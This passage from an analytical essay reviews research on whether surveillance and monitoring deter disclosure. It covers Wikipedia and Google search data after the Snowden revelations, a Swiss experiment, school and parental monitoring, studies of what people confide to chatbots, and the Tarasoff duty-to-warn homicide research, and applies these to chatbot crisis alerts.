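|---|---|---|
| 30 more sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | 25% |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | 7% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | Not reported |

Only the drop for the terrorism articles was statistically significant, and Penney concludes that the revelations had no substantial effect on the security articles. But a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and before the correction, the estimated drop for the security articles was only seven points smaller than for the terrorism articles. The corrected figures support Penney's conclusion much better, so the size of the apparent chilling effect depends a good deal on the model.

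The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and other organisations brought against the NSA. The US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and that only two peaked in May. This is weak evidence against a drop in June 2013, because one big news story can give an article its busiest month in 2012 whether or not its traffic fell later. Salzberg also objected that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the model's 95% confidence band. But a band of this kind usually shows the uncertainty about the trend line, so it needn't contain 95% of the months.

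Salzberg's objection about timing is more serious. Without the Hamas article, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. Penney's model places any break in June, but when Salzberg moved the break to May, the change there was also significant. So the model alone can't show whether views fell because Snowden's documents frightened readers or because readers were losing interest in the bombing.

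In reply, Penney (2019) argued in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that Salzberg had illustrated his case with articles few people would be nervous about reading, such as those on Pakistan and Nigeria. The four articles with the highest privacy ratings were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of all four rose until June 2013 and then dropped, as a chilling effect would predict. But people would also look up most of these subjects after a bombing and then gradually stop. Penney replaced the extreme April figure for ammonium nitrate with the average of March and May and still found a drop, but the bombing could also have raised May's figure.

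Salzberg also found that views between 2015 and 2018 were often as high as before the revelations, which casts doubt on a permanent effect. However, the later figures count visits on all platforms, and combined mobile and desktop figures only go back to 2015, according to *Recent research* (2017) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. The recovery could therefore partly reflect a change in counting. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court denied Wikimedia's petition, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

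The Wikipedia data are consistent with a modest chilling effect in the summer of 2013, but they don't establish its size or show that it lasted. They are also a poor guide to how people behave in a crisis. Someone idly curious about dirty bombs gains little from reading about them, so B is small in the earlier inequality, B > p × C, and even a slight fear is enough to put them off. Someone who badly wants to talk about suicidal thoughts has a much larger B, but may also have more to lose if their family finds out than a Wikipedia reader does from an intelligence agency that will probably never contact them.

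### Google searches

Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied the same revelations using Google Trends, which shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. They had raters judge how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government and how embarrassing the search would be if other people found out. They compared searches before and after June 2013. Penney reports that they found a 5% fall in searches for certain sensitive terms, in data that ended in mid-December 2013.

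*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) covered 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The 2017 version covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations, and found that searches for both government-sensitive and personally sensitive terms fell.

The personal searches are more relevant to chatbots. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker described a fall in searches for terms such as "eating disorder" in countries that trade heavily with the United States. No government was likely to prosecute anyone for that search. If the revelations caused the fall, people were reacting to a general sense of exposure, as Solove would predict, and some may have gone without helpful health information.

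But the changes were small, and it's hard to show that the revelations caused them. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". According to the post, American searches for words that might interest the government fell slightly while overall search volume kept rising. Google Trends can't show whether the people who stopped searching were frightened, had lost interest or had gone elsewhere.

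Some people moved to search engines that promised not to store data about them. Two weeks after the first NSA stories, Lever (2013), in *'Privacy' search engines see jump after NSA row*, reported that two of these, DuckDuckGo and Ixquick, had gained traffic. Google's market share did not noticeably fall. A later study of DuckDuckGo's traffic from 2012 to 2015 also found a strong increase starting in June 2013. Part of any fall in searches on Google may therefore have been displacement, with people asking the same questions on another site.

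### The Swiss experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of hearing about surveillance from the effect of other news by randomly choosing who hears about it and when. Festic, Büchi and colleagues did this in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. ("Dataveillance" is the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online.) For six weeks in autumn 2023, the participants received a prompt every three days, 19 in all. They thought the study was about how people read news online.

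Each prompt began with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, the participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned surveillance rather than an ordinary one. For one prompt, the ordinary article reported a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared their data could be used against them under the ban.

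Festic and colleagues then measured three things. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online, from 1 to 5. They said whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. For some subjects, they were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, and could answer it or say that they didn't feel comfortable doing so online. The first measure records only stated comfort. The other two also record a small action, but no one had to publish anything or reveal a secret that could lead to an unwanted visit.

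| Outcome | Effect of the surveillance version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort sharing an opinion (1 to 5) | −0.17 points | −0.21 to −0.13 |
| Comfort searching for information | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Comfort disclosing personal information | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

All three effects are small. If 60% of people would normally be willing to search, an odds ratio of 0.87 would lower that to about 57%. An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower the share willing to answer a personal question from 60% to about 54%. For opinions, the estimated effects for individuals ranged from about −0.50 to +0.17, so a few people may have become more comfortable after reading about surveillance. Festic and colleagues suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by asserting that freedom.

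These within-person effects compare each participant's answers after a surveillance article with their answers after an ordinary one. Since the articles came in random order, lasting differences in personality or circumstances can't explain the results. The study also compared participants who happened to receive many surveillance articles with those who received few. Participants who received more were less comfortable searching (p = 0.031), but there was no clear relationship for sharing opinions (p = 0.11) or disclosing personal information (p = 0.39).

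The experiment was not well suited to testing whether the chill wears off within days. Nearly everyone received a surveillance article most of the time (typically about 13 times out of 19), so participants' total exposure didn't differ much. For opinions, the estimated difference between someone who always got the surveillance version and someone who never did was −0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.26. The true figure could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1. That range includes both no lasting effect and one several times larger than the immediate effect.

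Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.013 points per prompt, or 0.23 points over the study, which is more than a single surveillance article lowered it. Perhaps people got used to the questions or came to trust the researchers. But comfort with disclosing personal information declined over the six weeks.

The cause of the immediate effect is also less clear than the headline result suggests. The surveillance version raised participants' general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, yet it lowered their comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17. The general questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a passing worry. But participants may also have reacted to the particular danger in the article. A woman who reads that period-tracking data could be used against people like her learns something specific about the risk of discussing abortion online.

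For chatbots, this would suggest that a news story about police turning up after someone confided in ChatGPT could matter more than a general statement that the company reviews conversations. The Swiss study didn't compare specific stories with general notices, so it can't confirm this.

Festic and colleagues think the experiment underestimates how much people censor themselves. In focus groups with 33 participants, some said they had censored themselves less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. This is plausible, although the researchers had shown them their own results first, which may have influenced what they said. People in the control condition also already knew about data collection, so the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder rather than the full effect of being watched.

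It is the best experimental evidence that hearing about surveillance makes people more guarded on ordinary subjects, but it is much weaker evidence about suicidal thoughts. The participants were members of the public answering questions on assigned subjects, most of which probably mattered little to them. The small average effect could understate the effect on the few people with something serious to lose, and overstate it for someone so desperate to talk that a reminder about privacy makes no difference.

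### Studies that found little or nothing

Festic and colleagues also review studies showing that people don't always become more guarded when they learn about surveillance. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave 500 Austrian students, most of them women, different kinds of knowledge about online privacy. None of it had a significant effect on their behaviour, and students who learned facts about data collection reported fewer chilling effects over time. The facts may have replaced a vague fear with a more accurate, less alarming picture. In the earlier model, a user who overestimates p, the chance of an unwanted consequence, should likewise become more willing to talk after learning the true figure.

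The Austrian and Swiss results may differ because participants were told different things. An explanation of how data collection works can make readers feel more in control, while an article about women deleting an app gives them examples of people who had reason to be afraid. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in their participants and measures.

Two studies of new laws also found little self-censorship. One examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. Slightly more comments were deleted in the first two months, but there was no other sign in the number or tone of comments that people were holding back. The other study followed 504 people in Hong Kong through the introduction of the national security law and found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents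 of the government were more afraid of the law, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully and then to take part more in politics on the site.

The Hong Kong result resembles the behavior of some crisis-line callers, who keep calling but choose their words carefully. Counting posts or chatbot conversations wouldn't reveal this caution.

Surveys suggest larger effects. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45% said they held back from various online activities because of data collection. Such answers may pick up small hesitations that experiments miss, but people may also present themselves as more careful than they are. If a third of chatbot users say in a survey that monitoring would make them hold back, that is therefore weak evidence that a third would actually do so.

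### Monitoring at school

Many American schools use monitoring software that resembles chatbot monitoring much more closely than NSA surveillance did. Companies such as Gaggle scan what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems. When the software flags something, people may review it and alert the school, which can call in a counsellor, the parents or the police. Students can see consequences that a Wikipedia reader never would, such as a classmate being taken out of a lesson.

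In a 2021 survey of American students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, about six in ten agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they might be monitored. About eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for when they knew someone was monitoring them. These figures are much more striking than the Swiss results, but they measure agreement with a statement, not what the students did. The statements are also broad enough that being more careful could mean not looking up ways to get help or just not looking up games during a lesson, and "true thoughts" could be about suicide or about a teacher.

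Monitoring doesn't silence every student, though. In 2025, the Associated Press and The Seattle Times investigated school surveillance after a district in Vancouver, Washington, released nearly 3,500 student documents that monitoring software had flagged. Students had written about depression, suicidal thoughts, bullying and eating disorders, sometimes in schoolwork and sometimes in what read like private notes. Some may not have known about the software or may have forgotten about it, and others may have hoped that an adult would read what they wrote.

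No one can tell from flagged documents how many other students kept quiet or wrote the same things on their own phones. Switching devices is especially easy for these students because the software generally covers only school accounts and devices, and many teenagers carry their own phones. The leak also shows that students have more to fear than the intended response. A student who trusts the school counsellor may still worry that a mistake by the district will let a stranger read a private note.

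In 2023, RAND, a research institute, reviewed the use of school monitoring software to detect suicide risk. School staff described alerts that had identified at-risk students they might otherwise have missed, but RAND found little research on how accurate the software was or whether it prevented harm. Without comparing similar schools with and without monitoring, nobody can say whether it identifies more at-risk students than it makes harder to find.

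School monitoring is the closest of these cases to a chatbot that can alert parents, since it involves the same age group, the same kinds of danger and adults who will act. But students write in school accounts mainly to do required homework, while people who confide in a chatbot have usually gone there to talk. Chatbot users would therefore give up more by keeping quiet, and they may not find another place to talk that they like as much.

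### What parents know

Many studies had found that teenagers behaved better when their parents knew where they were and whom they were with, and researchers long saw this as a benefit of parental monitoring. In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000), the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that these studies had measured what parents knew, not how they had found out.

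Stattin and Kerr asked 703 fourteen-year-olds in Sweden and their parents about three possible sources of parents' knowledge: what the children volunteered, what parents learned by asking, and rules that required children to say where they were going. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them. What children volunteered also explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour than parents' surveillance efforts did.

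The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that surveillance fails. Teenagers who behave well have less to hide and can tell their parents more, while parents of troubled teenagers have more reason to monitor them. Still, if most of what parents know depends on their children's willingness to talk, monitoring that makes children less willing could leave parents knowing less overall.

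Skyler Hawk and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2013 study that followed Dutch teenagers and their parents over several years. When teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy, for example by going through their belongings, the parents tended to know less about their lives a year later. This seemed to be at least partly because the teenagers had become more secretive. Following the same families over time makes it less likely that the secrecy came first and caused the snooping, but a third factor, such as an already worsening relationship, could have caused both.

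The Dutch result is a reason for caution about chatbots that send parental alerts, but an alert about acute distress is much less intrusive than a parent reading a diary. Teenagers may accept alerts if they know about them beforehand and the alerts contain only what parents need to keep them safe. They may feel differently if they first learn of an alert when a parent confronts them about something they told a chatbot in confidence. Neither study dealt specifically with suicidal thoughts, and learning of a planned suicide attempt in time to intervene may be worth a year of conflict at home. Alerts could help most in families where the teenager tells their parents very little, but those teenagers may also be the quickest to stop confiding in a chatbot that reports to their parents.

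## What do people hold back from AI chatbots?

People were confiding in computers long before ChatGPT. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than in traditional assessments. It also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which pooled earlier studies and found that people disclosed more personal information on computer forms than by other methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Weisband and Kiesler attributed this to computers creating "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that answers disappear into the machine.

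A user who has heard about OpenAI's reviewers or its alerts to parents has less reason to believe that chats are private. If people open up to machines because the conversation seems private, visible monitoring could remove some of the advantage chatbots have over therapists.

### Believing that someone is watching

Gratch and colleagues tested the effect of this belief. They recruited 239 people through the classified ads site Craigslist to talk to SimSensei, an animated interviewer that asked about things like sleep and responded with nods, smiles and sympathetic remarks. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the interviewer was fully automated, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the interviewer said. Separately, they varied whether a person was actually operating it.

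Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of making a bad impression than those who believed a person was operating it (scores of 16.54 versus 18.61). They also scored lower on a measure of how much people try to look good to others (56.29 versus 59.76). Whether a person was really operating the interviewer had no detectable effect on either score. One participant complained about the supposed listeners, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

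These differences are modest. Gratch and colleagues report an effect of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgement, which would be fairly large, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also excluded 85 of the 239 recruits, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked whether a human or a computer had controlled the interviewer. The results therefore apply to people who believed what the researchers told them. Some chatbot users will assume that nobody reads their chats, whatever the policy says, and others will assume that somebody reads everything.

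Both scores come from questionnaires, so they show how people felt rather than what they revealed. The same team's journal paper adds some evidence about behaviour. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), human observers and facial-expression software found that people who believed the interviewer was automated were more open, including in showing sadness. The institute was describing its own research, but observers' ratings are harder to dismiss than questionnaire answers.

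The supposed listener in this experiment could judge people but not do anything to them. The researchers promised both groups anonymity, and nobody had reason to expect an ambulance. So the experiment is about embarrassment more than fear of intervention, while chatbot users may also have to fear that a reviewer will message a parent. But the participants thought someone was listening to every word, and chatbot users face only a chance that a reviewer will read what they write. That chance is highest when they write openly about suicide, because the software flags such messages.

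### Experiments that found little difference

Later experiments have not always found that people tell machines more. *Digital Confessions* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2024) compared disclosure to a chatbot and to a human in an experiment with 286 people. Participants' ratings of how intimate their own disclosures were did not differ between the two. They feared the chatbot's judgment less but trusted the human more. Only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were.

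Users' lower fear and lower trust when talking to a chatbot may have offset each other. If so, monitoring could make users disclose less to a chatbot than to a human listener, because an alert to a parent ends their anonymity without giving them more reason to trust the chatbot.

Other results point in the opposite direction from SimSensei's. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it wasn't human. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI could build more closeness than human partners in emotional conversations, but only when it was labeled as human.

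These findings conflict with those of Gratch and colleagues less than they seem to. A human conversation partner can keep someone company as well as judge them, but the supposed listener behind SimSensei could only choose from recorded lines. OpenAI's reviewers are more like that listener, since users never talk to them. People may open up more when a chatbot seems human and less when they know a stranger could read the chat.

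People may also care whether a chatbot will remember what they say. A participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) didn't want to share personal information because a human might eventually forget it, "but a chatbot will never forget". Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel tested this idea in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) with two versions of a chatbot. One called itself a friendly stranger and said it would not remember the conversation, while the other called itself a companion and said it would. Each participant talked to one version on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies.

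When loneliness was the first topic, people who talked to the stranger version of the chatbot felt more comfortable disclosing. When hobbies came first, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed talking to the companion version more. The researchers logged every conversation with both versions, so any extra comfort came from what participants believed about the chatbot's memory.

Many people use a chatbot for ordinary things long before they mention suicide to it, as Sophie Rottenberg did with recipes and cover letters. By then they may not mind that it remembers them, but they could still mind that it can contact their mother.

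### Why people in distress turn to AI

None of these experiments involved people deciding where to seek help in a real crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues studied people much closer to that decision. Before their survey, they collected 3.3 million posts written in 33 Reddit communities between January 2023 and January 2026. Software compared the posts with example sentences about AI use and about severe distress or suicide risk, and found 2,008 that resembled both. The researchers read 230 posts and developed 27 themes, including fear of judgement, the cost of therapy and worries about privacy.

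When three researchers applied these themes independently, their agreement was fairly low (0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The themes are therefore more useful as a source of survey questions than as a measure of what Reddit users think. Some people want escalation, though. One poster asked whether saying something very direct to set off all the chatbot's safety protocols would bring in a human, or whether they could reach someone by phone without going that far. Someone in this position has a reason to exaggerate the danger rather than hide it.

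Of the 202 adults in the survey, 71.3% were seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, so most were not using AI for lack of treatment. Only 15.3% had gone the whole past year without professional help, and 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts during that year. Respondents could choose several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person.

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
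| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

At least 22% of participants said they wanted to avoid being a burden without also saying that they lacked someone they trusted, so the two reasons were distinct. One wrote that turning to people would mean having to be useful to them in return for their support.

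Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants for their single most important reason. Interpersonal reasons, such as burden or judgement, came first for 49.0%, and practical barriers, such as cost, for 18.8%. Only 5.9%, or about 12 people, chose distrust or fear of the care system, although about 43 had said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. The researchers acknowledge that their list had more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have inflated the 49.0%.

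Fear of consequences seemed much more important in Blanchard and Farber's study of therapy clients, but the clients they recruited had already hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist. Nearly half of the participants here had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so they had much less reason to expect a forced hospital stay.

For the minority who feared telling a professional, a chatbot that can involve other people would bring back part of the risk they were trying to avoid. Some would have few alternatives. AI was the only source of support for 16.3% of participants, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is only about 23 people, but if someone like them stops confiding in a chatbot, nobody else may know they are in danger.

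Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that participants wanted some of what a therapist provides without the therapist's procedures and reporting obligations. This is plausible because only 34% wanted AI to act like a therapist, while large majorities of those at risk wanted things therapists do, such as acknowledging distress and checking beliefs against reality. But the survey didn't measure whether participants thought anyone else could read their chats. Some may have wrongly believed their chats were private because a chatbot told them so. Participants who more often reported that a chatbot had promised confidentiality also tended to rely on AI more (correlation 0.28), though this doesn't show that the promise caused the reliance.

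People who avoid others to spare them may still be willing to contact someone. Participants who reported that a chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such link (odds ratio 0.91). The difference may arise simply because people with supportive friends get more suggestions to talk to someone they know. But Varadarajan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated how inconvenient others would find it to help them. If that holds in a crisis, some users who dread an alert to a friend are overestimating the harm it would do (C in the earlier inequality).

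### Preferences about crisis responses

The survey's finding that people at higher risk leaned less towards crisis resources or a handover comes from how participants ranked six replies to a user thinking about suicide, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Three replies focused on continuing the conversation and adapting it to the person. The other three offered crisis resources or a handover to a human. The score is

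average rank of the three conversation replies − average rank of the three resource or handover replies

It runs from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring resources or a handover.

| Participants | Score | Average rank of conversation replies | Average rank of resource or handover replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal ideation in the past year | +1.30 | 4.15 | 2.85 |
| Any suicidal ideation in the past year | +0.54 | 3.77 | 3.23 |
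| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 | 3.54 | 3.47 |

The average ranks can be calculated from the scores because the ranks 1 to 6 always average 3.5. They show that participants with the most markers of risk were, on average, nearly indifferent to crisis help rather than opposed to it. But an average near zero can also result from strong opposing views that cancel out. And because the score combines crisis resources with a handover to a human, we can't tell from it which of the two appealed less to people at higher risk. A hotline number stays inside the conversation, so someone could welcome it and still dread the handover.

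More importantly, the score measures preference, not concealment, because nobody in the survey had to choose between disclosing and avoiding a consequence. Someone who ranks a handover last can still tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they badly need to talk, while someone who ranks it first in a calm moment can hide those thoughts during a crisis.

### Worry about privacy and what people type

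In surveys, many ordinary users express concern about privacy but still disclose personal information to chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47.0% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, and 35.3% discussed their finances. At least 29% must therefore have considered chatbot conversations sensitive and still discussed health in them.

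*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American users about how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots. Their average comfort was 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 70.0% were uncomfortable sharing medical information. The sample was younger and better educated than the US population because the researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances. Participants also said they rarely read privacy policies (an average of 2.38 out of 5), so many people could be using a monitored chatbot without having seen the policy that describes the monitoring.

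Researchers call this gap between concern and behaviour the privacy paradox, though it need not be a contradiction. In the inequality B > p × C, a question about comfort mostly measures p × C, the chance and harm of something going wrong. Someone who can't sleep and wants to talk also has a large B, the benefit of talking. "Health and wellness" is also a broad category, so a user may ask ChatGPT about back pain but not mention suicidal thoughts.

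People may also forget their concerns during a conversation. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some described grief and trauma in detail. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, though a few used only text because they thought they were more likely to reveal something by accident when speaking. Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often thought chatbots were riskier for their privacy than search engines or period-tracking apps, but said the chatbots' follow-up questions led them to share more.

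Other users distinguish between the chatbot and the company that runs it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions such as Replika. Many were very open with the companion about their feelings but took steps to keep personal information from the company. One participant shared secrets in the "medium range" but not the deepest ones. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), 11 interviewees worried that their conversations might reach other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues. One participant feared "being reported" for expressing political dissatisfaction.

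Hiding one's identity is different from hiding a danger. A user who leaves out their surname and credit card number protects themselves against a data leak, but a risk monitor can still detect that they want to die, and the company can connect this to their account. So the precautions people already take don't show whether they would hide risk signals. A user who learned that the chatbot could alert someone might have to start hiding feelings they had shared freely.

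Tran and colleagues also tested what makes people object to having their conversations shared. They gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which an outside organisation received ChatGPT conversations, and varied seven features, including who received them and why. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate participants found the sharing. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was to assess mental health or to target advertising.

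If people feel the same way about crisis alerts, asking permission in advance could matter more than choosing the right recipient. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already asks for permission, but parental alerts depend mainly on the parent. However, none of the scenarios involved a relative or a police officer. Adults were fairly indifferent between a hospital and a government agency, but a teenager would probably care more whether an alert went to their mother or a crisis counsellor. Participants also only rated the scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether they would have typed anything different.

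### What happens when people see a notice

A few experiments have shown chatbot users a policy or a warning, but none told them that someone might intervene. *Do Privacy Policies Matter?* (Gautam, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied 26 people using a voice-based mental health chatbot, half of whom first heard a summary of its privacy policy. Average willingness to answer personal questions was 3.62 out of 5 in the group that heard the summary and 3.48 in the group that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

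This result is very weak evidence that policies make no difference. Gautam had calculated that the study needed 204 participants, but it had only 26. The averages and their spread are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.7. The group that heard the policy also did not understand it significantly better than the other group, so they may have learned little from the summary that they hadn't already assumed. Participants rated how willing they would be to answer each question but did not have to answer it. They were less willing to answer more sensitive questions, which suggests that the ratings could at least detect a large effect.

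A warning during the conversation may make people hold back more than a policy at the start does. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot, with and without a panel that pointed out sensitive details in their messages. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive information in their task materials. With it, all ten became aware of such details. Participants anonymised information that the panel flagged, and some began leaving details out before the panel could flag them. However, participants made little effort to protect sensitive information that the panel missed.

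The study was very small, and the information came from task materials such as emails, not from the participants' own crises. Still, if people mainly protect what a notice draws their attention to, a warning that talk of self-harm may trigger an alert could lead them to withhold the words the detector needs. A general privacy statement might instead lead them to remove names and addresses, which would interfere with detection much less.

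*Disclose with Care* (2026) offers some evidence that people can remove identifying details without losing the substance of what they said. In that experiment, 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot, and some could edit the transcript afterwards. Those who had AI help with the editing disclosed less identifying information, with no loss in the quality of the interview data. This may not apply to people trying to prevent an alert, who would have to remove signs of danger rather than clues to their identity.

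None of these studies compares what users disclosed before and after a visible change in monitoring, such as the introduction of parental alerts or Trusted Contact. A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that makes this comparison. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users write explicitly about suicidal plans or intent, but there is no estimate from before a change to compare this with.

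The closest large-scale evidence concerns what people say about privacy. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh of 2.5 million posts from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users. Users there became more aware of privacy and more sensitive about it after reports of security incidents and the launch of features that raised privacy questions. News about a chatbot thus seems to reach its users and worry some of them. But the posts don't show what users tell ChatGPT. Someone who complains on Reddit about being watched may still tell it about suicidal thoughts, and someone who has stopped doing so may never post about why.

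## Do people who threaten others hide it when reports can follow?

A man who hides a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend puts her life at risk, whereas someone who hides suicidal thoughts mainly risks their own. She is safer if he discloses the plan and somebody acts on it, even if he regrets telling anyone. The disclosure inequality, B > p × C, omits her safety because it covers only what the user expects to gain or lose. A company deciding when to call the police has to consider her safety as well.

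### Frightened users and users with a plan

A new father may have unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby and be horrified by them. He wants to know whether he is dangerous and how to make the thoughts stop, so he has a lot to gain from talking. But if he believes a chatbot can report him, he may keep quiet for fear of losing the child. If he was never going to act on the thoughts, he gets less help by keeping quiet and nobody is safer.

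A person planning an attack may want practical advice or just an audience, but fears being stopped. A company can't ease that fear by promising a gentle response, as it can for the frightened father, because only a promise to let the attack happen would reassure the attacker.

Visible monitoring may also help by deterring attackers. Someone who avoids asking a chatbot for help because it might report them loses a possible source of help, though the company loses a warning. OpenAI relies on deterrence in a related area. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material with a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations may lead to a report to the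 authorities. The policy aims to reduce such searches, whereas a fall in mentions of suicide could mean that a policy had backfired. But the warning protects ChatGPT more than children if people only move their searches to another service.

Many people fit neither description. Some are angry but undecided, and a listener they trusted might talk them out of violence. The best-known legal case on the subject involved a man who went to a psychologist for help and later killed someone.

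### The duty that followed Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 1960s. After Tatiana Tarasoff rejected him, he saw a psychologist for depression and admitted that he wanted to kill her. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor decided to release him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar murdered her.

Her family sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim against such danger". This can mean warning the victim or telling the police. Critics predicted that patients would stop talking about violence or avoid therapy, and one predicted the end of effective psychotherapy.

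Most other states adopted some version of the rule, about half of them by 1986. Many made it mandatory, usually for a serious threat against someone the therapist could identify. Eleven had discretionary laws, which let a therapist break confidentiality over a threat but don't require it. A few had no rule, and Virginia's courts rejected the duty. Because states acted at different times and in different ways, researchers could compare changes in their homicide rates.

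### Did mandatory warnings lead to more killings?

The economist Griffin Edwards made that comparison in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and concluded that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. In a state of five million people, that would be about 20 more homicides a year.

An earlier version, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, explains the method in detail. It uses death certificates from 1981 to 2003 and a fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

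log of homicide rate = α × mandatory + β × discretionary + other factors + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory" is 1 in the years when a state has a mandatory duty and 0 otherwise, and "discretionary" works the same way. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as one always being more violent than another, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls. The other factors include unemployment, police spending, alcohol taxes and suicide rates. The coefficient α measures how much a state's homicide rate changed after it adopted a mandatory duty, compared with what the model would otherwise predict. A value of 0.05 means a rise of about 5%.

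Edwards suggests several ways a law meant to prevent killings could cause them. Patients might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists might avoid the subject or turn away risky patients. In each case, a dangerous person misses treatment that might have helped.

Surveys of therapists give this some support. Edwards cites one from 1978 in which 25% said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and one from 1993 in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But Edwards acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposed them to lawsuits. The homicide data don't distinguish between patients withholding their thoughts and therapists avoiding those patients, so the study is not direct evidence of concealment.

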